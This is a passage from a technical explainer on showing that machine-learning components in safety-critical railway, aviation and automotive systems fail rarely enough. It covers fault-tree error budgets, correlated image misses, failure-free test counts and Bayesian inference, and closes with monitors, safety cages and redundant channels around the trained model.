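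More data would solve only part of the problem. With 10,000 readings, the estimates would be accurate enough to lower the SIL 4 threshold from 6.1 to 4.2. But if the distribution is normal, even 10,000 readings will probably include none above 4.2, so the developers still cannot check the curve beyond the threshold.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes the true distribution is known, which developers would have to justify in a real application. Physics may justify that assumption for one sensor reading, but nobody knows the distribution of a million pixel values in images of fallen trees. Braband and Schäbe conclude that developers should restrict the types of model they use in critical systems, or have a simpler conventional system check every dangerous decision.

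### An alert for taxiing aircraft

Pai derives a limit for a neural network that processes images. He doesn't assume a bell curve, but he does have to assume something about how errors in successive images are related. His example is a system that warns pilots on the ground before they enter a restricted area of an airport. The network searches images from a camera at the front of the aircraft for "No Entry" signs. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai considers only the alert.

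The pilots look for the signs themselves and remain the main safeguard, so the safety analysis rates a missing alert as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Pai uses a fault tree to divide this limit among the parts of the system. A fault tree is a diagram that branches down from an unwanted event to its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, engineers add their probabilities, as long as these are small. If all the causes must occur together, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the causes are independent. According to the National Research Council's *Probability and Reliability Analysis* (1998), the basic events at the bottom usually correspond to equipment failures.

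The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert. Its causes include a malfunction of the cockpit indication, random hardware failures and a wrong result from the AI component, which can confirm a sign that does not exist or fail to confirm one that does. Following aviation practice, Pai leaves out logic errors in the conventional software. The system has a single channel, so a malfunction in any part of it can affect the alert.

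The tree also corrects a mistake that Pai found in the earlier study. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missed sign as a loss of the alert and counted only false alerts as malfunctions. Pai objects that the network can miss a sign while every part of the system is available and working, so he classifies a missed sign as a malfunction.

His correction does not alter the numbers, because both failures have the same limit. If a loss had been less serious than a malfunction, the earlier tree would have set the network's error budget too high. The distinction also affects the choice of countermeasures, because a self-test before taxiing can detect a dead camera but cannot identify signs the network will fail to recognise.

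Pai keeps the budgets of the earlier study and assumes an average flight of four hours. At 10⁻³ per flight hour, the alert may malfunction in 0.004 of flights. The fault tree gives the AI component 0.0004 per flight, a tenth of this. An aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs per flight on average, so the permitted probability of missing a sign is

0.0004 / 2 = 0.0002 = 2 × 10⁻⁴,

or one sign in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation. The two are equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

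This budget has to cover both missed signs and false detections, but Pai uses all of it for missed signs. He also assumes that the camera works and that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign. He acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic if they leave out false detections.

### From missed signs to missed images

The AI component's software checks the network's results for 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detected it in at least six, consecutive or not. The component therefore misses a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images.

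The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to work from a distance of 85 metres. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for evaluating the images, enough for 12 images at ten per second.

Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, independently of the other images. The probability of missing the sign altogether is then

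P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, added up from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the first term is

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵,

and the other five terms raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. This is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The probability reaches the limit exactly at p = 0.124. Pai requires the network to miss at most 0.1 of the test images that contain a sign, and so keeps a margin in case it performs worse in operation.

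A network that misses one image in ten would thus meet the limit of one missed sign in 5,000. The permitted error rate p depends strongly on how many detections the confirmation rule requires. It could be as high as 0.17 if five were required, but only 0.08 if seven were. Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and used a Poisson approximation to calculate a permitted error rate of 0.19. According to Pai's formula, this combination misses about two signs in 5,000, twice the limit.

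Requiring fewer detections also causes more false alerts. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images that contain none, again independently. The software falsely confirms a sign in about one in 90,000 sets of 12 images if it requires six detections, but in about one in 5,400 if it requires five.

Pai also proves that the network's failure probability is the same quantity that machine-learning engineers call the generalisation error, if every error counts equally. Developers can therefore use an error rate that they measure anyway. For images with a sign, this is the false negative rate, and Pai's limit of 0.1 for it is equivalent to a recall of at least 0.9. (Recall is the share of those images in which the network finds the sign.)

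Another of Pai's requirements is harder to apply. It limits the share of missed images in a set of 12 to 0.187, which permits at most two misses. A network with p = 0.1 and independent misses meets the safety target, but it would miss three or more images in about 11% of sets. The limit could serve as a warning sign during tests, but a network should not fail its assessment because individual sets exceed it.

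### When successive images fail together

The derivation depends on the misses being independent. In 1.2 seconds, neither the light nor the dirt on the sign changes much, and the aircraft moves only 19 metres, so if the network misses the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. The following table shows the results for different degrees of correlation between misses, with the network's miss rate fixed at 10% of images.

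| Results within a set of 12 images | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| Always the same in two successive images | 0.0013 | 6 times |
| Always the same in three successive images | 0.0037 | 18 times |
| The same in all 12 images | 0.1 | 500 times |

Linking the images in pairs is enough to exceed the limit. In the last row, the 12 images provide no more information than one.

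Real misses are more likely to follow a mixed pattern. Suppose the network never recognises one sign in 100 because the sun is directly behind it, and misses each of the others in 9% of images, independently from image to image. Its average miss rate per image is still about 10%, but it misses slightly more than one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. Almost all of these signs have the sun behind them. The network can meet the target only if fewer than one sign in 5,000 is of this kind, which cannot be determined from the average miss rate per image.

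Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and that the condition of independence "is not met". He argues that the requirements still meet the safety target because he derived them mathematically from it. He adds that random errors lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is consistently wrong. A network that performs at least as well as the random model would therefore meet the target too. He uses the independence assumption only to set requirements. Testers must not use it to show that the component meets them, and must test with realistic, correlated images.

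The argument from construction does not hold, because the requirements follow from the target only if the misses are independent. A network that always gets all 12 images of a sign right or all 12 wrong can meet the limit of 0.1 per image, and the software can apply the six-out-of-twelve rule correctly, yet the component misses one sign in ten. Pai's comparison with the best and worst cases supports the same conclusion, because consistent errors are worse than random ones. He also calls the requirements conservative because a system with a single channel gets the strictest budget. This supports the figure of one sign in 5,000, but not the derivation of the per-image limit from it.

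His last point is sound. His list of requirements also contains the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs, and he expects testers to verify it with correlated images. If they do, a network with strongly correlated misses will fail, but the protection then comes from the test of whole signs rather than the limit of 0.1 per image. Developers can still use the per-image limit as a minimum standard, because a network that misses much more than this is unlikely to pass. An assessor should not accept compliance with the per-image limit as evidence that the component meets its safety target.

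The developers of the freight train's obstacle detector should therefore state the limit per obstacle and count each complete approach to an obstacle as one trial. A hundred images of the same fallen tree then count as one piece of evidence. This makes testing much more laborious, because every trial needs a new obstacle or at least new conditions.

### The dispute over failure probabilities for models

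Pai's fault tree departs from aviation practice because it includes a failure probability for something other than hardware. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers failure probabilities and development assurance under separate headings. For software, the FAA's *AC 20 115D* refers developers to the standard DO-178C, and they should meet all the objectives it sets for the software's level. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022) explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

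The inputs of conventional software also depend on chance, so Pai's definition of a failure probability could in principle apply to such software. If a tenth of all days are wet, the train with the wrong brake table for wet rails has a failure probability of 0.1 per day. But this number has no practical use, because anyone who knows about the error corrects it. For unknown errors, any number would be a guess. A favourable guess might even do harm if developers used it to justify fewer reviews and tests.

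Braband and Schäbe consider a trained model to be a different case, because its developers cannot remove all the errors. Leaving these errors out of the budget amounts to setting their rate to zero, which would plainly be wrong for a network that misses up to a tenth of all images. If the hardware of the aircraft alert used up the whole limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, any missed signs would push the total above the limit.

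Pai defends his fault tree by defining failure probability in terms of how often each input occurs. Engineers normally use fault trees for hardware, but fault trees can also work with probabilities defined this way.

Agreement on the principle does not settle what to measure. Braband and Schäbe mention Putzer's earlier proposal (2019) of an error rate λ_AI for AI systems, which is similar to a hazard rate but has no concise definition. Pai's definition is precise, but the difference between missed images and missed signs shows that a well-defined rate can easily refer to the wrong event.

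Neither side wants to replace careful development with a quantitative limit. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both a development assurance level and a quantitative limit for components with trained models. Braband and Schäbe still require an analysis of the model, whatever share of the error budget the model receives.

When a model's errors are frequent enough to measure, the case for assigning it a failure probability is stronger than the case against, because the calculation would otherwise omit known errors. The probability has to refer to the event that matters, such as a missed sign, and it applies only where inputs occur about as often as the developers assumed. At the strictest levels, the objection from aviation becomes convincing again, because an error probability of 0.000025 derived from 100 readings depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve. Developers could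 conceivably check a limit of one missed sign in 5,000, or one missed obstacle in 2,000, by testing.

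## Showing by tests and operating experience that errors are rare enough

Suppose a component fails with probability p each time it has to act, independently of all other times. The probability that it gets through n tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If p is the highest permitted probability of failure per test, a component that only just exceeds p should have at most a 5% chance of passing all n tests. This requires pn to be at least ln 20, or about 3, so testers need about 3/p tests without a failure. For a 1% chance, they need about 4.6/p, because ln 100 is about 4.6. Engineers call these 95% and 99% confidence. The rule also works for hours of operation, with p as the failure rate per hour.

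For the alert for taxiing aircraft, the safety target led to a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs. The test therefore has to include

3 / 0.0002 = 15,000

independent approaches to a "No Entry" sign, all without a miss. The freight train's obstacle detector, which may miss one obstacle in 2,000, needs 6,000 approaches to different obstacles.

Testers can also plan a test that permits some misses. For the aircraft alert, permitting one miss raises the required number of approaches to 4.74/p, or 23,700, and permitting two raises it to 6.3/p, or 31,500. The testers have to choose the number of permitted misses in advance, because if they kept extending the test until the result was good enough, a bad component would get several chances to pass.

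Good components also often fail such a test. An alert that misses one sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 approaches without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about one sign in 142,000.

Engineers disagree about what "95% confidence" means. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the classical meaning, which is that the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the failure rate were above the limit. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives a Bayesian meaning, which is that the chance that the software meets the limit is more than 19 in 20. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the two meanings would lead to almost the same number of tests.

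### The hours required for each SIL

Ladkin applies the rule to the limits in IEC 61508. The last column of the table converts the hours into years for a single device running continuously.

| SIL | Demands without failure (95%) | Hours without failure (95%) | Hours without failure (99%) | Years for one device (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 340 |
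| 3 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1, ten times the figure in the table, but this is probably a misprint. Their value for SIL 4, 3 × 10⁸ hours, matches the table. The permitted failure rates for SIL 1 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of 1,000, so the required hours must too, but their two values differ only by a factor of 100. Five years earlier, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gave 3 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1, which is the figure developers should use.

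A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would take six years to accumulate the hours needed for SIL 3 and 60 years for SIL 4. Ten prototype trains would take 600 years for SIL 3. Braband and Schäbe also find that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model.

The 2003 edition of the railway standard EN 50129 recommends far less for SIL 3 and SIL 4, namely one million hours of operation and at least two years' experience, together with a safety analysis and detailed records of changes. One million hours without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is enough only for SIL 1. The rest of the evidence for SIL 3 or SIL 4 would have to come from the safety analysis.

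Most hours of train operation provide no evidence about how often the model misses obstacles, because no obstacle appears. If the model is allowed half the failure budget for SIL 3, the rule requires 60 million hours. At one obstacle per 10,000 hours, a train would meet 6,000 obstacles in that time, the same number as before. Testers can therefore replace the 60 million hours with 6,000 staged obstacles, which would take 300 days at 20 approaches a day. This is valid only if the staged obstacles resemble real ones and the estimate of how often trains meet obstacles is correct.

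### Conditions for relying on operating experience

Developers sometimes want to reuse a component that has worked elsewhere for years. Safety engineers call this a proven-in-use argument. IEC 61508-7 contains an annex on the statistics, but Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider it sparse and sometimes misleading. They report that many developers just want to "put in the numbers", which usually fails because the conditions for the calculation do not hold. The main conditions are:

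- The component receives the same kinds of input, equally often, in its old and new use.
- Someone notices and records every failure.
- The operators record how long each unit was in use.
- The component and its failure rate stay the same throughout, so experience with an earlier version does not automatically count.
- Each demand is independent of what happened in earlier ones.

A detector with fixed parameters can meet the last condition more easily than an operating system. An operating system keeps its internal state from start-up to shutdown, so Ladkin counts that whole period as one trial. A log of 10⁸ hours may then contain few trials, none of which will recur exactly. A network that processes each image separately keeps no state from one image to the next, and the software that combines its results can reset its state for each sign or obstacle.

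The condition about inputs is more controversial. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs be identical in the old and new use, because even a small difference can matter. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. This combination is absent from the operating records but occasionally occurs in the new application. Schäbe and Braband require only that the environments be similar and that the statistical assumptions hold approximately. They rely on a theorem by Grigelionis, according to which many independent causes of failure, each acting rarely and at an unchanging rate, together produce failures at a constant rate, whatever the details of the individual causes.

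The theorem justifies assuming a constant error rate within one environment, but not applying that rate to another. For example, the detector that misses obstacles against a low sun does worse on a line that runs due west. However, requiring identical conditions would rule out operating experience for any open railway line, because weather and obstacles differ from year to year. A reasonable assessor would accept similar conditions if the developers have compared everything known to affect the errors, such as light, weather and type of obstacle, although any unrecorded difference would remain a risk.

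Schäbe and Braband illustrate the risk with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had completed about 50,000 treatments before the first incident and count each treatment as one hour without failure. This supports an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, six times the limit for SIL 1. One of the software errors appeared only if the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so experience with new operators made the machine look safer than it was.

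Operating experience also does not carry over when the surrounding system changes. A navigation component worked without error on the Ariane 4 rocket, and its developers reused it on Ariane 5 with reduced testing. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so a number in the software exceeded its permitted range, and the rocket failed on its first test flight in 1996.

For an obstacle detector, the condition that someone notices every failure is particularly hard to meet. If the detector misses a branch and the train pushes it aside, the miss may go unrecorded. If people notice only a share d of the misses, the testers need 3/(dp) obstacles without a recorded miss. When half the misses go unnoticed, the requirement therefore rises from 6,000 obstacles to 12,000.

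### Hoeffding's bound

Pai calculates the number of test images for the aircraft alert with a different formula. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error rate measured in a test is likely to be from the true error rate:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of independent test images and ε is the tolerated difference. If δ stands for the highest acceptable value of the right-hand side, solving for n gives

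n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The network may miss at most 12.4% of images in use, and Pai permits it to miss 10% in the test. He takes half of the difference, 0.012, as the tolerance and chooses δ = 0.001:

n ≥ 7.601 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02,

which means 26,393 images. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, unless the testers have drawn one of the misleading samples, which make up at most one in 1,000.

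Hoeffding's inequality applies to any error rate, including 50%, where measured values scatter most. Pai therefore calls the sample size a pessimistic worst case and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would require only about 6,800 images for an error rate near 10%.

Even 26,393 images do not show that the alert meets its safety target, which is defined in terms of missed signs. Applying Hoeffding's formula to signs, with a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁴, would require about 95 million signs. The rule for tests without failures requires about 34,500 signs at the same δ, so it is far more efficient for rare errors.

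Readers can also mistake δ for the rate at which the alert fails. Pai chose 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but δ is the probability of an unlucky test sample.

The images also have to be independent. At ten images per second, a camera records 26,393 images in 44 minutes. At 12 images per approach, they come from about 2,200 approaches. If the network gets either all the images from an approach right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is only about 2,200, and the tolerance grows from 0.012 to 0.042. A measured miss rate of 10% would then be compatible with a true rate of 14%, which is above the permitted 12.4%.

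If the developers use the same images to choose the best of 50 versions of the model, δ has to cover the probability of an unlucky result for any of them, and the number of images required rises to about 40,000. Pai also suggests using the formula for the size of the training set, but it does not hold there in this simple form, because training adjusts the parameters to those images.

### Failure rates too low to test

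Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examine requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for systems in civil aircraft. The number looks extreme, but for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still means a chance of about 10% of at least one such failure. Their calculation starts from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

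t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An even chance of 10⁹ hours without a failure requires first observing 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Correcting errors during the test helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. The total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure after 40 failures and corrections, and 70 times the average time to the next failure after 130. Frequent errors show up early, so those that remain are rare and take longer to find. Developers who retrain a detector after every miss can expect the same pattern, and retraining may also introduce new errors.

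Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure if they tested one unit, or 114 years if they tested 10,000.

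The 1.14 million years apply to a system that receives ten inputs per second. Butler and Finelli note that the expected time drops to 16 days if a system receives only one input a month and testers can check each in a tenth of a second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test per input, but this exception matters for functions that seldom have to act, such as stopping for an obstacle.

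*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) applies the argument to image classifiers. A classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car if only one failure in 10⁹ is allowed. The failure-free rule would require 3 × 10⁹ independent images, or nine and a half years of video at ten images per second. The limit of one in 10⁹ makes sense only if a single misclassified image can cause harm. For the aircraft alert, 15,000 approaches to signs are laborious but feasible. Testing alone is therefore realistic for some trained models, but not for a model that must meet a limit near 10⁻⁹ per hour by itself.

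### Using evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that a tester who already has good reason to trust a system needs less test evidence. Bayesian statistics expresses this trust as a prior, the probability distribution assumed for the failure rate before the test. However, nobody can justify a complete prior for a new system, and when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape.

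Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, requires only a partial statement. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure probability is at most ε, a goal stricter than the limit p. (This ε has nothing to do with Hoeffding's tolerance.) Many priors fit this statement, and the method picks the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test. If there are no failures, the worst prior puts the share θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence c that the system meets the limit then satisfies

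c / (1 − c) = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n),

and the required number of tests is

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

For the aircraft alert, suppose the goal is ten times stricter than the limit, so ε = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and p = 2 × 10⁻⁴. The table shows how many tests are needed for c = 95%.

| Confidence θ before the test | Approaches without a missed sign |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28,600 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
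| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical rule requires 15,000. A prior confidence of 90% reduces this to less than a third, whereas 50% gives no advantage because the calculation is so pessimistic about the other 50%. The last row shows the weakness of the approach, since an assessor who accepts 95% beforehand needs no test. The whole argument therefore depends on the evidence for θ.

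That evidence can come from simulation, verification and experience with similar systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high initial confidence could reduce the testing that driverless cars need to a feasible amount. But Littlewood and Strigini show that a record of successful products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has produced n successful products and no unsuccessful one, and nothing else is known, the expected probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 92% after ten successes and reaches 95% only after 18. The formula also applies only if the new product resembles the earlier ones. Few developers of trained models have such a record, so Zhao and colleagues look for prior confidence mainly in simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car.

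A single failure can greatly increase the number of approaches required. If θ = 90% and the assessor also assumes that the failure probability is at least 10⁻⁹, then after one missed sign the worst prior puts the share θ at this lowest value, where a miss would be extremely unlikely. The assessor then needs about 65,000 approaches instead of 4,200, which is also far more than the 23,700 the classical rule requires. The assessor therefore has to justify the lowest value as carefully as θ.

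Other work deals with imperfect test data. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds the probability that one failure directly follows another and the assessor's confidence that the tests depend on each other. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider logs that record errors without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms. They calculate that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Developers should therefore decide what to record before they collect operating experience.

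### The mileage of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known case of trying to prove safety by operating experience. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used classical statistics to estimate how many miles this would take. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Under the failure-free rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, which would take 30 billion miles without a death to show with the same confidence.

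According to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020. Even if there had been no deaths, this record would have supported only the claim that the death rate was at most 15 per 100 million miles. The calculation assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, but companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities.

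Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner because they are more frequent. Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.4 per million miles (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.62). If human drivers have one such crash per million miles, the fleet's lower rate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The human crash figures used for comparison have to come from similar roads, weather and times of day, because a fleet that stays off icy roads will look better than the average driver even if it drives no better. The definition of a crash must also match, because companies may log every contact while many human drivers never report a dented bumper. An assessor should ask who carried out the analysis and whether outsiders can repeat it with the original data. Even convincing evidence of a lower injury rate does not prove a lower death rate, because the rare fatal crashes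 may have different causes.

Some analysts have used disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system, as a substitute measure for crashes. Zhao and colleagues consider predictions of how often disengagements occur useful for planning but not for safety claims. A takeover is not an accident, and drivers who come to trust the system may take over less often even if safety has not improved.

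### Targeted tests and simulation

If one obstacle in 100,000 is an overturned lorry in fog, a random sample of 6,000 obstacles has a 94% chance of including none. As with a balanced test set, testers can include more of these cases and then weight the results by how often the cases occur in use, which is called importance sampling.

Suppose the testers simulate 10,000 approaches and put an overturned lorry in fog into 1,000 of them. This makes the case 10,000 times as frequent as in reality, so each miss counts as only 1/10,000 of a miss. If the detector misses 200 of these lorries, they contribute

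200 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

to the overall miss rate, far below the limit of one in 2,000. The test has nevertheless revealed that the detector misses 20% of lorries in fog, which the developers should correct. If such lorries are ten times as frequent as assumed, their contribution is also ten times as large, so the weights have to come from real data. Salako and Muhammad report criticism that scenario tests still need a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop, how much risk remains and how well the simulation matches reality.

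Simulation can also answer questions that operating records leave open. If a car brakes and no collision follows, the records do not show whether it needed to brake. Developers can simulate what would probably have happened if it had not braked, but they have to assume how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad therefore regard such results as plausible estimates that may not be definitive.

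To check a simulator for the obstacle detector, the developers could stage 300 approaches on a test track, reproduce each one in the simulator and compare the results case by case. Similar overall miss rates would not be enough to show that the simulator is accurate. If the detector misses six obstacles on the track and six different ones in the simulator, the miss rates agree, but the simulator is wrong in 12 cases.

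Even if all 300 results match, the failure-free rule shows with 95% confidence only that the simulator is wrong in at most 1% of cases. The detector could therefore miss 1% of real obstacles, 20 times the permitted share, without missing any in the simulator. Running more simulated approaches, even a billion, would not lower that 1% limit. To reduce it to one case in 2,000, the developers would need 6,000 matching approaches on the track, as many as they would need without a simulator.

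Developers can do better only if they have other reasons to trust the simulator, such as separate measurements of how the camera responds to fog and glare. Otherwise, simulation is most useful for finding weaknesses, because they can repeat any simulated miss on the track. Failure-free simulation can also raise the prior confidence θ in a Bayesian calculation, but only as far as the evidence for the simulator permits.

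## Monitors, redundancy and fallback around the AI component

Tests can seldom show that a trained model meets a strict limit by itself, so designers try to make safety depend less on the model. Braband and Schäbe suggest this to avoid the complicated calculations for a high safety integrity level (SIL). In their proposal, a simpler conventional system, developed to the required SIL, checks every dangerous decision and blocks it if necessary. Safety then depends entirely on this system, so none of the failure budget has to be allocated to the model.

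Suppose a model plans the movements of a robot arm. A conventional controller compares the arm's position and speed with fixed limits and cuts the power if the arm leaves its permitted space. The controller needs only the joint readings and a few limits set by engineers, so it works without any information about how the model selected a movement.

The dangerous decision for the freight train's obstacle detector is "no obstacle". The second system could check this only by finding obstacles itself, and if a simple program could do that reliably, the railway would not need a trained model. Simple checks are therefore easier to find for actions, such as a speed or a movement, than for how a system interprets camera images.

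TR 5469 describes three designs: switching to a fallback, limiting the outputs to a safe range, and combining several models with a voter. Designers can use them alone or together.

### Switching to a fallback

In the first design, a monitor checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal values for signs of failure. If it finds one, it switches the system to a fallback, which may be a conventional controller that does the job less well or may just cut the power. The monitor may also contain a trained model, but the developers then have to justify that it is independent enough of the model it monitors.

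The monitor must react early enough for the system to reach a safe state. Suppose thick fog suddenly blocks the view of the train's camera, which had a clear view 1,500 metres ahead. At 120 km/h, the train needs about 1,140 metres to stop, so it can stop within the stretch last observed to be clear if the monitor detects the fog within about 11 seconds. If detection takes 20 seconds, the train runs about 310 metres beyond that stretch. Even a fast monitor cannot protect against a car that drives onto the track after the fog has come down.

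Stopping is safe for a freight train in most places, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a train with a burning wagon should not stop in a tunnel. In such cases, the fallback has to be a controller that can continue the journey. For the train, this controller could use a conventional short-range sensor. If the sensor reliably detects obstacles at 50 metres, the train can continue at up to 24 km/h and still stop in time. Without a safe state or such a controller, a monitor can only report the failure, and designers have to rely on redundancy or exclude the situation from the operational design domain.

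### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually cannot verify how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, so TR 5469 recommends detecting such inputs during operation. Simple limits on input values rarely work for images, because every pixel in an unusual image, such as a picture of an overturned lorry, may have an ordinary brightness. Anomaly detectors instead compare the whole image with the training data, which should help in some cases, according to TR 5469.

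Other monitors use the model's own uncertainty. They may run the network several times with random parts switched off, compare the outputs of several networks, or read a classifier's reported confidence. A large spread in the outputs or low confidence indicates an unreliable result. However, TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that checks ten images per second and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. Limiting false alarms to one per day would require wrongly flagging only about one in 864,000 images. The designers could make the monitor wait for 50 flagged images in a row before raising an alarm, but this would take five of the 11 seconds available in the fog example.

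How the system reacts to an unfamiliar input also matters. In SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, the anomaly detector prevented unnecessary braking but also caused the car not to brake for many construction workers. A train that brakes for anything unfamiliar will instead brake unnecessarily, which is usually less dangerous but may bring traffic to a standstill.

TR 5469 tells developers to consider the performance of different monitors but gives no detection rates for them. These rates are hard to measure. If a monitor detected all of 300 different unfamiliar inputs, the rule for tests without failures would give 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of such inputs. But this holds only if the 300 represent the unfamiliar inputs that will occur in use, and developers cannot sample from situations nobody has thought of.

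### Limiting outputs to a safe range

In the second design, the model remains in control, but a conventional supervisor allows only outputs within safe limits. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. The limits must not be too tight, because a model constantly held at the limit behaves like the limiter and offers no advantage.

Fixed limits often suit moving systems badly. Suppose a model chooses the speed of a train approaching a red signal. A fixed limit of 40 km/h would be unnecessarily slow a kilometre before the signal and too fast 100 metres before it. The supervisor can instead use the stopping distance. With the same braking as before, the train can stop in time as long as

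d − (v + v²) ≥ 0,

where d is the distance to the signal in metres and v the speed in metres per second. This permits 112 km/h at 1,000 metres, 49 km/h at 200 metres and 34 km/h at 100 metres. Control engineers call such an expression a barrier function. If the supervisor starts braking before the value falls below zero, the train always stops before the signal, whatever speed the model asks for.

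This guarantee depends on the assumed braking rate. If the rails are slippery and the train decelerates at 0.3 instead of 0.5 m/s², it needs about 1,650 metres instead of 1,000 to stop from 112 km/h. The engineers therefore have to assume a cautious rate, which makes the train slower on most days.

The supervisor also needs a reliable value for d. The signalling system can provide it for a red signal, but for a fallen tree it comes only from the AI obstacle detector. If the detector misses the tree, the supervisor calculates the output limit correctly but from the wrong distance, and lets the train continue.

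### Redundancy and the freight-train calculation

If there is no simple check, designers can have several channels perform the same task and compare their results. Running the same model three times only helps against temporary computer faults, not systematic errors. To reduce systematic errors, TR 5469 recommends diversity in, for example, development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI.

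Gleirscher and colleagues apply this idea to the freight train. Each of their modules has two channels with separate cameras, computers and power supplies. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, although two differently trained networks could also be used. The voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If both report one, it uses the shorter of the two distances. If the channels disagree and the disagreement persists, it signals a fault.

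The module therefore misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. Gleirscher and colleagues assume an error probability of 0.04 for each channel. If the errors are independent, the probability for the module is

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

They also assume that an obstacle or a degraded image, for example in fog, occurs twice in 24 hours. A single module would then fail dangerously

2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴

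times per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ instead, which does not match its own formula. The mistake has no effect on the conclusion, because both figures are far above the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for SIL 3.

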